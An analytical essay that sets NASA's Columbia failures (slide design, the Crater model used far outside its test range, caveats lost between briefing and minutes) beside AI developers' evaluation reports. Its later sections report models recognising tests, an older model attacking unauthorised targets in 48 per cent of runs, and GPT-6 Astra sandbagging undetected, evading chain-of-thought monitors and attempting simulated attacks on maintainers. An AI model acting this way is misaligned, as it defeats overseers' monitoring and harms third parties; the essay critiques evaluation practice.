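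Tufte supports his thesis by counting how much text different formats hold. By his figures, documents laid out as slides contain between 2 and 10 per cent as much text per page as best-selling non-fiction books, and popular news sites show 10 to 15 times as much as slides do. A reader objected on Tufte's site that a printed web page is a poor unit of measurement. When he printed two news pages, one filled more than four sheets, while the other took fewer than two and lost its right-hand edge. Tufte replied that even with the largest type he would expect about a fivefold difference. Slides surely hold less text than books, but the counts do not measure how much readers understand, and readers can miss a caveat on a dense page as well as on a sparse one.

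The AutoContent Wizard was probably the software feature that most encouraged thin writing. It offered ready-made headings such as "Goals and Objectives" and usually suggested no more than three to five bullet points per slide. An author who accepts those suggestions adopts the program's structure for the argument before thinking about the evidence. Slide 6 does not look like an example, since the engineers came up with its technical title and elaborate hierarchy themselves.

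Bullet points were also common at NASA before PowerPoint existed. Tufte cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and complained of the "little goddam bullets" in his briefing books and on slides. PowerPoint went on sale in 1987, so Feynman's complaint supports Tufte's dislike of bullet points but weakens Tufte's case against PowerPoint. Athel Cornish-Bowden, another reader of Tufte's site, wrote that he rarely saw presentations full of bullets and that one could make equally bad slides with other software. If people in different professions make different slides with the same program, custom must explain a good part of the difference. Annetta Cheek, who coordinated plain-language work at the US Federal Aviation Administration, told Harris that people who read their slides aloud would otherwise read from note cards.

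A controlled experiment could separate the effect of the format from the effects of haste, custom and skill. Mark Reilly, another visitor to the site, asked Tufte for such objective evidence. Tufte compared PowerPoint to a drug that companies were giving to millions of unwilling patients without a trial. He cited no experiment on presentations, but called the accident board's experience "a fairly clean test" of PowerPoint on serious problems. The test was not very clean, because the investigators saw slides from one agency after a disaster and had no written reports for comparison in which the same engineers explained the same findings under the same deadline.

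Harris's article has a similar gap. Michael Miller, a cognitive psychologist at the US National Defense University, told Harris that people who see a presentation again after some years can usually recognize the slides but often can't recall what was on them. This is a reason to doubt that people who recognize a slide learned much from it. But it is no reason to think that prose would have worked better, because people generally recognize things more easily than they recall them, and there was no comparison group who had read the same material as prose.

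An experiment that bore directly on Columbia would give three comparable groups of managers the same finding and the same time to read it. One group would get slide 6, another a slide with an honest title, and the third a page of prose. Each manager would then say whether they wanted pictures of the wing. Comparing the two slides would show the effect of the writing, and comparing the better slide with the page would show the effect of the format. Tufte's collection of bad slides can't separate these effects, because nearly all his examples are both badly written and in PowerPoint.

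### Slides in place of reports

Better evidence supports a narrower complaint, that NASA's engineers used slides as their only record of technical decisions. After the accident, an independent panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, checked whether NASA had made the 15 changes the accident board wanted before the next launch. In August 2005 it judged that NASA had fully met 12 of them. Harwood (2005) reported in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* that seven of the panel's 26 members added a harsh annex of their own.

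In that annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) wrote that engineers often recorded decisions and the reasons for them only in PowerPoint charts or e-mails. In some cases they had defined technical requirements in a presentation, obtained approval with a cover letter, and never copied the requirements into a formal document. When the panel asked for data, NASA often sent a presentation with no engineering documents to support it. The seven members thought many young engineers did not know how to write a formal report or why they should.

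This harm differs from the one Tufte found in slide 6. Someone who opens the slides two years later can't ask the speaker what a vague line means, as a listener at the briefing could, and may have no way to reconstruct why a requirement exists or what evidence supported it. The accident board had contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where contractors put their technical recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed correspondence and briefing slides did not count as finished work.

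Tufte overstated the Return to Flight Task Group's position when he later wrote that both it and the accident board had concluded that PowerPoint was inappropriate for engineering reports. Only seven members signed the annex, which they described as "not a set of conclusions" but a summary of symptoms they had observed. They also accepted the use of PowerPoint in engineering to present talking points and limited data to a group.

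Some of what Crippen and colleagues observed also counts against blaming the software, because NASA's staff could soften a finding in a prose document or a public statement as easily as on a slide. They criticized a written document on how NASA was accepting the risks of the next flight. It marked some known risks as "accepted" without giving a reason, and it had no named authors or approval signatures. They also complained that officials were calling the redesigned fuel tank "safer", the "safest ever" or even "fixed", when nobody had established how dangerous the old tank was or measured the improvement.

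### The foam review of 2006

Tufte returned to the subject in 2006, when somebody leaked 33 slides on the fuel tank. NASA's tank engineers had prepared them for the review that would decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly that July. The slides summarized the work on the foam since the accident. Tufte thought that work had probably cost more than a billion dollars.

He disliked most of what he saw. The main slides had few numbers and often no units, and the photographs had no scale. Titles and logos took up about a fifth of every slide. He estimated that the equivalent of ten slides had essentially no content, and that the engineers could have fitted the rest and more on a single large sheet folded into four pages. He liked the idea of a detailed summary near the beginning but thought the summary itself was a mess. The tone reminded him of an advertisement, and he worried that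 the poor presentation might be a sign of poor engineering.

From the public documents he had read, Tufte nevertheless judged NASA's decision to launch reasonable and well informed, and wrote that he would have voted for it. He put the risk of losing the shuttle at a "cloudy" 1 in 100, with the recent changes to the foam adding to the uncertainty. Even the slide format's best-known critic found a bad presentation and a sound decision in the same flight review. People had also examined the risks at length by other means, so the decision did not depend on the slides alone.

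Tufte also noticed that the back-up slides, kept at the end of a presentation for questions, were better than the main ones, with more numbers and more careful thought. The engineers had put both sets in the same PowerPoint file, so the program can't explain the difference. More likely, they removed measurements from the main slides because they expected senior managers to see those and specialists to read the back-up slides. Boeing's engineers had divided their material in much the same way in 2003, putting the reassurance in the title of slide 6 and the alarming figures in a table on slide 7.

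## Test results used beyond the range of the test

The test range of a test or mathematical model is the set of conditions under which someone has checked its results against reality. A claim about conditions outside that range is an extrapolation. A kitchen scale that has proved accurate up to 2 kilograms is probably accurate for a slightly heavier bag of flour, but nobody would use it to weigh a small car, which weighs about 640 times that limit.

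People who assess dangers often have to extrapolate, because usually nobody has tested the case that worries them. Extrapolation is safer when the untested case is close to the tested ones, when a well-supported theory explains why the pattern should continue, or when a mistake would exaggerate the danger instead of hiding it. Boeing's engineers thought their mistakes would exaggerate the danger, because their model had a record of predicting too much damage.

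### What Crater was built to do

Crater began as an equation that engineers on the Apollo programme devised in 1966 for the pits that tiny meteoroids make. Others modified it between 1979 and 1985 for the tiles on the underside of the shuttle. NASA mostly used it on launch days to judge whether ice falling from the fuel tank could do harm. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody had used it for a shuttle already in orbit until Columbia's last flight.

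The equation gives the depth of the hole, *p*:

> p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ^0.27 · (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · τ^(1/6))

Here *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the piece of foam, and *ρ* is its density. *V* is the foam's velocity perpendicular to the tile, and *V₀* is the value of *V* needed to break the coating. *S* and *τ* are the strength and density of the tile. The number 0.0195 comes from tests, not from theory. If the foam's length and diameter both double and nothing else changes, the predicted depth doubles too. If *V* is no greater than *V₀*, there is no hole.

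The prediction for Columbia therefore depended heavily on *V₀*. Crater would have predicted no hole with the 208 feet per second measured for a piece of 3 cubic inches, since the normal velocity of Columbia's foam was only about 125. But across the four sizes tested, *V₀* fell by roughly 18 per cent each time the volume doubled. Continuing that trend to 1,920 cubic inches gives about 32 feet per second, close to the 33 that Parker and colleagues used. Doubling their value reduced the predicted depth only from 3.37 inches to 2.49.

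So the alarming result was also an extrapolation, and no test supported a particular depth. It was safer to infer that the foam would break the coating, since the coating would have held only if *V₀* were nearly four times the engineers' estimate.

The board compared the conditions of Crater's tests with those of the strike:

| Quantity | Range of the tests or model | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the piece | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
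| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Type of tile | One light type | The same type and a denser one |
| Tiles in the target | Single tiles | Groups of tiles |

The foam's volume and diameter were far outside the tested range. Its speed, density and proportions were within it, so someone who checked only those three would have found nothing wrong.

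How far the debris was outside the test range depends on the estimate of its size. Over the first weekend the engineers worked with two estimates. The larger, 20 by 16 by 6 inches, gives the 1,920 cubic inches on the slide, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The smaller, 20 by 20 by 2 inches, gives 800 cubic inches, a ratio of about 267. The board's ratio of 400 comes from a piece of 1,200 cubic inches, the size that Parker and colleagues also used for the carbon panels. Volume is a more relevant comparison than length because an object's weight, and its energy at a given speed, grow with its volume. An object with 640 times the volume is less than nine times as long in each direction.

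The board wrote that Crater predicts more damage than occurs when it is used within its range. The model's precision outside that range "is unknown", so the real damage could have been less or more than Crater predicted.

The engineers had practical reasons for using Crater anyway. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed one could hit the orbiter. Other programs, such as Dyna, could model larger objects, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because matching their results to tests would take too long. Crater produced results quickly. The engineer who ran it had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam.

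### Why the engineers discounted the damage

The Debris Assessment Team discounted the depths that Crater predicted because the equation had tended to overpredict and does not account for the dense layer at the bottom of each tile.

The model's record of false alarms came from small pieces, and the mistakes seem to have been about whether foam gets through the coating at all. The engineers themselves estimated that Columbia's foam was not a borderline case, so the record does not show that the model would exaggerate the damage from it.

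M. Elisabeth Pate-Cornell, a Stanford professor who had led a study of tile damage in 1990, reviewed Boeing's analysis soon after the accident. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, she said the engineers were "going a bit fast" in calling Crater conservative based on very few samples. A model that overestimates one danger can also leave out another, and she asked why the engineers' worst case did not include badly glued tiles, since her own study had found evidence that some of the glue had failed on earlier flights.

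The argument from the dense layer had some basis in physics, since a model that ignores a stronger layer should predict too deep a hole. But the engineers didn't know how much too deep for a piece of foam this size. Their second slide still said that the layer "will remain" even in the worst case. The heat analysts relied on this, and in each case of tile damage they finished, they assumed that 0.2 to 0.4 inches of the dense layer was still in place. For one tile missing from the landing-gear door, they calculated that the structure would reach 540 degrees Fahrenheit and wrote "No issue". That calculation would not have applied if the foam had gone through the dense layer.

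Both reasons would have been good for a small piece of foam, and the conclusion about the tiles may have been right. The accident did not settle whether it was, because the fatal hole was in a carbon panel. Boeing told the Los Angeles Times that it stood behind its work. According to the board's findings, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, NASA's tools for evaluating debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate.

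### The leading edge of the wing

The engineers had even less to go on for the carbon panels. They used a formula, similar to Crater, that engineers had checked in 1984 by firing ice at panels, because ice then seemed to be the only realistic threat. The ice cylinders were 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, or about 2.3 cubic inches each. The formula's purpose was to help designers decide how thick a panel had to be, not to predict the damage from a strike in flight.

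For an impact at 720 feet per second, the formula predicted a hole through the panel at any angle much above 15 degrees. Other analysts had identified 15 combinations of location and angle at which the foam might have struck. Twelve were on the tiles and only one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Interpolating between the engineers' figures for 20 and 25 degrees gives a penetration depth of about 0.29 inches at that angle, a quarter more than the panel's thickness.

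The panel would survive only if foam did at least a fifth less damage than the formula predicted. The engineers judged that foam would do that much less damage because it is softer than ice, but they had no test or calculation showing how much difference the softness made. The board called this judgment a "qualitative extrapolation".

No one analysed the panels further. The board thought this might be partly because so few of the predicted paths led to the leading edge, and partly because people at NASA had long believed that foam could not damage the panels. The 15 combinations were not necessarily equally likely, but even a chance well below one in 15 would have justified more work when the crew could die.

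In July 2003 investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a carbon panel at 777 feet per second. The block weighed less than the 2.7 pounds that the engineers had assumed for Columbia's foam. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reported that it punched a hole in the panel.

For both the tiles and the panels, a formula predicted serious damage and the engineers used their judgment to lower the estimate. Outside the test range, the formulas could have overestimated or underestimated the damage, but the engineers adjusted the estimates only downward.

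### AI tests that the models have outgrown

AI developers make a similar inference when they conclude from capability evaluations that a model poses little risk. The range of such a test includes the tasks, the tools and number of attempts the model gets, and the situation it seems to be in. A real user may give the model harder tasks, better tools and more attempts.

The inference works best when a model fails a test that is easier than the dangerous task. For example, a person who can't follow a recipe can't run a restaurant kitchen. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model can do the dangerous task, but the developer can no longer use the test to show that it can't. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so high that it has lost this use.

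In June 2025 a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety claims reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that the reports mostly did not support the companies' conclusions. The researcher's main complaint was that the companies often reported that their models did well on dangerous tasks, then declared the models safe enough without explaining how both could be true.

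In its report on the model o3, for example, OpenAI gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said the first was "reaching saturation", and the model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It could have been right, since answering questions about a pathogen is not the same as growing one. But OpenAI did not say what the model still lacked, or what result would have changed the company's judgment.

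A caveat also disappeared between two of Anthropic's system cards. In its card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". In the card for the Claude 4 models, it reported that they were below the threshold on this test but did not mention its earlier doubts, so readers who had only the new card had no reason to question the result. A test that could no longer rule out the danger for one model could hardly do so for a stronger successor, unless Anthropic had changed the test or its view of it.

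Saturation has become more common since then. Anthropic acknowledged it in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company was then relying on intuition to go ahead. In his view, a developer whose model does extremely well on every test for a capability should either presume that the model has it or find better tests.

Developers reasonably answer that tests are usually tidier than real work. The tasks are short, and they rarely depend on what a model did weeks earlier or require it to navigate a huge project. High scores may therefore overstate what a model can do in practice, much as Crater overestimated the damage from small pieces of foam.

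But this answer applies to every model with high scores, so a developer can't easily use it for only some of them. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. If the tests are a poor measure of real ability, they are also weak evidence for that distinction. Like Boeing's engineers, a developer who says that a test overstates the danger needs evidence that it does so in the case at hand, and by enough to change the conclusion.

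### How hard the testers tried

A low score can also mislead, because it may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's limits. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools or repeated attempts. Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability, and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

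Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a task. If a model has a 15 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.85^*k*, or 73 per cent for eight attempts. Whether one attempt or eight is the better measure depends on the danger. In AI research, a user can often run several versions of a program and keep the best. Someone making a weapon might lose months to each failure or be unable to tell which attempt had worked, so the eight-attempt figure could overstate that risk.

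The 2025 review also compared two testers' results on the same tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic said in its report that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's, which may be true, but it didn't explain why. A reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have thought the newer model was far less capable than METR had already shown the older one to be.

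A model trained not to help with weapons may also score low because it refuses questions it could answer. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI counted refusals as successes and called the result a conservative upper bound. OpenAI had better grounds for calling its result conservative than Boeing's engineers had for Crater, since counting a refusal as a success can only raise the score. But the score could still be too low if OpenAI gave the model poor tools or too few attempts, because the adjustment corrects only for refusals.

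### A survey of sixteen employees

By February 2026 Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It rated the risk as very low in that month's risk report. METR reviewed this part of the report and saw the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published.

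The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Even if all 16 had ticked it, Anthropic could not have concluded that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people write in any figure.

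Five of the 16 originally gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed that the model met the threshold. But one of the five had not answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

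METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was more concerned that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 might have misunderstood the threshold in the opposite direction, and the follow-up could not have revealed this. The survey's wording may also have affected the answers, since its title named the level of danger that Anthropic hoped to rule out and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people are good at judging how much AI helps them, because its own experiments with software developers had suggested otherwise.

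Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate, say, weapons research either. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence from several fields. It also pointed out that AI could make progress dangerously fast without replacing researchers altogether, for example if models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

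METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though for other reasons. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. In an earlier review of Anthropic's argument about sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) had also agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

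Public use is a valuable test because it covers far more tasks and users than any developer could arrange. However, its results arrive after the model is released, so they can't justify the decision to release it. A good record can also create false confidence, as earlier foam strikes had at NASA. METR avoided this mistake by limiting its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It stated that the conclusion did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

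### What developers now use instead

In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic based its judgment about automated research partly on the pace of its own work. It reported that the model was far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the speed of development. It also reported that external tests were consistent with this.

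Measuring the pace of research requires less extrapolation than a test does, because it measures the outcome people are worried about. A picture of Columbia's wing would have had the same advantage over Crater. But this measurement gives little warning, since a sustained doubling of the pace can be seen only after it has gone on for a while. It also requires people to judge how much of the speed comes from AI, using data that mostly stay inside the company. Mowshowitz so disliked how Anthropic discussed the same danger in its November card that he headed his comments "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

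For biological weapons, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and found only modest differences. This is a much smaller extrapolation than the one from 3 cubic inches to 1,920. But it is only as reliable as the judgment about Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had been somewhat uncertain whether that model was below the higher threshold, CB-2. The same uncertainty applies to Opus 5.5, but Anthropic did not repeat it in its summary of the newer model's results. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a developer relying on a long series of such comparisons could also cross a threshold without ever finding a difference large enough to change its conclusion.

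### Models that recognize a test

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Good behaviour in the test would then be evidence only about situations the model takes for tests. The ability to recognize tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, has grown as models have become more capable.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The company reported "only modest behavioral effects" from this so far, but said the trend deserved close attention.

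The figures in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during an automated audit of its behaviour, and an AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

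These numbers come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, which criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43 per cent figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 would behave badly in 43 per cent of real cases. The choices could be trivial, and awareness could make the model more careful or less. But as cheema points out, Anthropic has published neither the direction nor the size of the effect for Mythos 5.2, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results. Boeing's engineers at least knew that the softness of foam would reduce the damage to a carbon panel, even if they didn't know by how much.

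Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. The company acknowledges that evaluation awareness makes it less confident in its own assessments, and in its August risk report it listed as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is "more prevalent than we believe". In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it had raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

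OpenAI stated the general limit more directly when it expanded the alignment discussion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after publishing the card on 3 September. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also clarified which tests it had constructed after training the model, which helps readers judge the range of the tests, because good behaviour in situations that resemble the training is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

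## How caveats drop out as a finding is summarised

People who act on a technical finding often get it from a summary, so a caveat doesn't help them if the summary leaves it out. On the morning of 24 January 2003, NASA's engineers explained at length how little they knew about the damage to Columbia. Within two hours their finding had become one sentence in a log, without the reasons for doubt, and the minutes of the managers' meeting didn't mention the foam strike. The accident board reconstructed these events from transcripts, logs and interviews, and Spaceflight Now reprinted its account.

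### The slide about pictures

The first caveat dropped out the day before the briefing. The Debris Assessment Team learned at its meeting on the afternoon of 23 January that it would not get pictures of the wing. Many members still thought the request was right, and they wanted the Mission Evaluation Room and then the Mission Management Team to hear their concerns. They discussed adding a slide about the pictures to the next morning's presentation but eventually decided against it.

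The board gives no reason for the change of mind, though it describes several pressures on the team. That morning Barbara Conte of Mission Control had offered to ask for pictures through her own department, but Rodney Rocha had declined. He thought the programme's managers would still have to agree, and he had no definitive data to persuade them. Team members also told investigators that engineers who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule from colleagues and managers.

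The engineers could describe the foam strike vividly when asked. Boeing analysts on the team recalled that Calvin Schomburg, the tile specialist, phoned to ask why they needed pictures. They compared the foam to a large cooler and gave its speed as 500 miles per hour. When he pressed them, they added that if something went terribly wrong, with pictures they would at least know what had happened. Slide 6 gives the foam's size as "1920cu in", without the comparison to a cooler.

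Without the extra slide, the engineers gave the managers a written finding but no request for pictures. The slide might not have changed anything, since the managers had already refused them. But it would have shown the team's request to Don McCormack, the Evaluation Room's manager, an hour before he spoke to the people who could approve it.

### From the briefing to the minutes

The engineers began briefing McCormack at 7:00. They went through five scenarios, each with a different estimate of the foam's size and point of impact, and said that a sixth was unfinished but looked similar. They were confident that they had done the analysis properly given the information they had. They also stressed two large uncertainties. They did not know where the foam had struck, and they were using Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than those in its tests.

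At 8:00 McCormack joined the Mission Management Team's meeting, where the foam was the third topic. He and Linda Ham, the chair, briefly discussed it as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of maintenance between landing and the next launch.

| Step | Key words | What was still there | What had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7:00 | No safety-of-flight issue found, but many uncertainties | Doubts about the point of impact and about Crater | The slide about pictures |
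| McCormack's spoken summary, without charts | "there is a lot of uncertainty in all this" | Doubts about the foam's size, angle and point of impact; one case unfinished | The doubt about Crater |
| Ham's first restatement | "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage" | Local heat damage | All the uncertainty |
| Ham's second | "no issue for this mission, nothing that we're going to do different" | Possible repairs | McCormack's "yet" |
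| Ham's third | "It would be a turnaround issue only?" | Repairs | The large missing piece of tile that McCormack had just described |
| Ham's last | "similar to what we've had on other flights" | Schomburg's opinion | Any sign that this strike was unusual |
| Evaluation Room log, 8:59 | "there appears to be no safety of flight issue" | The word "appears"; likely repairs | The reasons for doubt and the unfinished case |
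| Official minutes | None | Nothing | The foam strike |

McCormack did tell the managers that the analysis was incomplete and that the foam's size, angle and point of impact were uncertain. But he introduced Crater as "their official evaluation tool", so they heard the engineers' warning as an endorsement. He also didn't explain that a different point of impact might change the answer, or that the engineers wanted pictures for that reason.

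Ham's first restatement made the biggest change, because it turned a statement about an analysis into one about the wing. McCormack had said that the thermal analysis did not indicate a potential for burn-through, and Ham restated this as "No burn through". McCormack then answered that the engineers did not see a safety-of-flight issue "yet" in anything they had looked at, which Ham restated as "no issue for this mission".

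McCormack reopened the subject, saying there could still be significant tile damage. Ham asked what he meant, which was the closest anyone came to asking a technical question. He said a whole tile might be gone, with damage perhaps reaching the lowest layers. She asked whether that would only be a turnaround issue, and he said "Right."

Schomburg then said that, in his opinion, there was no danger to the flight, but some people listening by telephone could not hear him. Ham, the chair, repeated this for them and added the comparison with other flights, so they heard the specialist's view only in her words. The comparison was weaker than it sounded, because the piece of foam of similar size that came off on a recent flight, STS-112, had hit a booster rocket, not the wing. The board says managers never examined this difference.

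Restating a finding is a sensible way to check that one has understood it, and Ham phrased two of her restatements as questions. McCormack could have corrected her, but he agreed each time. However, she checked only the conclusion. If she had asked what might make it wrong, McCormack could have told her about the size of the foam, which the engineers had explained to him an hour earlier.

The log entry is worded a little more cautiously than Ham's last version, so the wording did not grow firmer at every step. But its author called the finding the "bottom line" and left out everything that might have led a reader to question it. Ham and Frank Moreno, a manager responsible for the flight's payloads, approved and signed the minutes. Anyone who relied on the minutes to follow the mission would not have known that the managers had discussed the foam.

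### After the meeting

McCormack's remark that the analysis was incomplete seems to have made little impression. Two days later, after an e-mail from Rocha, McCormack promised to correct any belief Ham had that the team had finished by the 24th. He told her on 27 January that the work had continued, but by then he could also report its final conclusion, that there was no safety-of-flight issue.

By 28 January the finding had become simpler still. A safety contractor wrote in a log that someone had asked whether safety staff took part in "the decision to say that the ascent debris hit (left wing) is safe". The answer was that one safety engineer had been involved and agreed with the analysis. The engineers had said that a limited analysis showed no danger, a much weaker claim than that the wing was safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003)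 reports that investigators met the claim of "no safety-of-flight issues" in briefing after briefing.

People can also lose a caveat by sending different results to different readers. Bob Daugherty, the landing-gear specialist at Langley, found in simulations that the crew could survive a landing with two flat tyres, but it would be a very serious malfunction. He sent his most unfavourable scenario only to his own managers and a few engineers at the Johnson Space Center. He sent the favourable results to a wider group there, including Rocha and other members of the Debris Assessment Team. Each message may have been accurate, but most of the recipients saw only the favourable results.

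### A test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 produced a similar chain of summaries. One of the company's main findings was that Astra keeps to the tasks its users have authorized. OpenAI tested this by giving models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checking whether they went after targets they were not authorized to attack. An incident involving the site Hugging Face had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing, and the company designed the test afterwards. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target in 48 per cent of cases, while Astra did so in none.

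The doubts about training and evaluation awareness that OpenAI later spelled out apply to the zero, and how much it shows also depends on the number of runs. If a model has no failures in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

OpenAI published three texts on launch day: the system card, a two-page digest titled *Safety overview* (2026), and the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared the next day. Socket, a software security company, soon gave its own reading in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

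| Step | Key words | Limits stated alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment section of the card, as revised on 9 September | A lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" | Remaining failures, awareness of tests, limits of monitoring, relation to training |
| Overview at the front of the card, as it now stands | "staying within its authorized scope" | A sentence referring readers to the limits in the alignment section |
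| Safety overview, 3 September | The same claim | None |
| Launch announcement, 3 September | "the world's most intelligent and aligned model"; 48 per cent against 0 | Sol's figure is for the model "without production safeguards" |
| TechSpot's description of its article | "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | The words are OpenAI's |
| Socket's blog post | 48 per cent against 0 | Worse results from independent testers |

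The overview in the card is almost identical to the separate *Safety overview*, but it has an extra sentence saying that the alignment section explains what the results show about other situations, "including the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness". OpenAI probably added this sentence when it revised the section on 9 September. It is an improvement, but readers still have to look further to find out what the limitations are. Readers who relied on the launch-day texts were not told that there were any.

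The announcement also shows how choosing one number over another can remove a caveat. In the *Safety overview*, OpenAI described a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a real improvement but far from a complete one. In the announcement, OpenAI left out the simulation and put the comparison of 48 per cent with zero near the top, just after telling customers that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence". Much further down, a table gives Astra a failure rate of 2.4 per cent on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 22 per cent for the older model. Customers would have learned more about the limits of Astra's good behaviour from the simulation result or the 2.4 per cent rate than from the zero.

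Socket pointed out that the announcement left out independent tests, described in the system card, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. But Socket itself dropped a qualification when it repeated the comparison with Sol. OpenAI had written that Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time "without production safeguards", the protections that the company normally runs around a model. Omitting those words makes Sol, the older model, look worse than customers would have found it.

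A second finding about Astra lost less when it was summarised. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

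OpenAI gave this finding its own item in both overviews and opened each item by stating plainly that Astra's monitorability had decreased. The description of InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions "a substantial decline in chain-of-thought monitorability" but omits a reassuring caveat, that the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors. One launch can't prove that a separate item helps a finding reach the news, but a journalist can copy a finding with its own heading more easily than a condition attached to another, favourable finding.

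The wording still became firmer between the overview and the announcement. In the overview, OpenAI wrote that it had "not seen evidence" of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded" to tasks needing little reasoning. In the announcement, it wrote that Astra "still appears to struggle to conceal" the reasoning needed for complex tasks. OpenAI kept the hedge "appears", but turned a failure to find hidden messages into a sign that the model has difficulty hiding its reasoning. NASA similarly turned an analysis that indicated no burn-through into the statement "No burn through".

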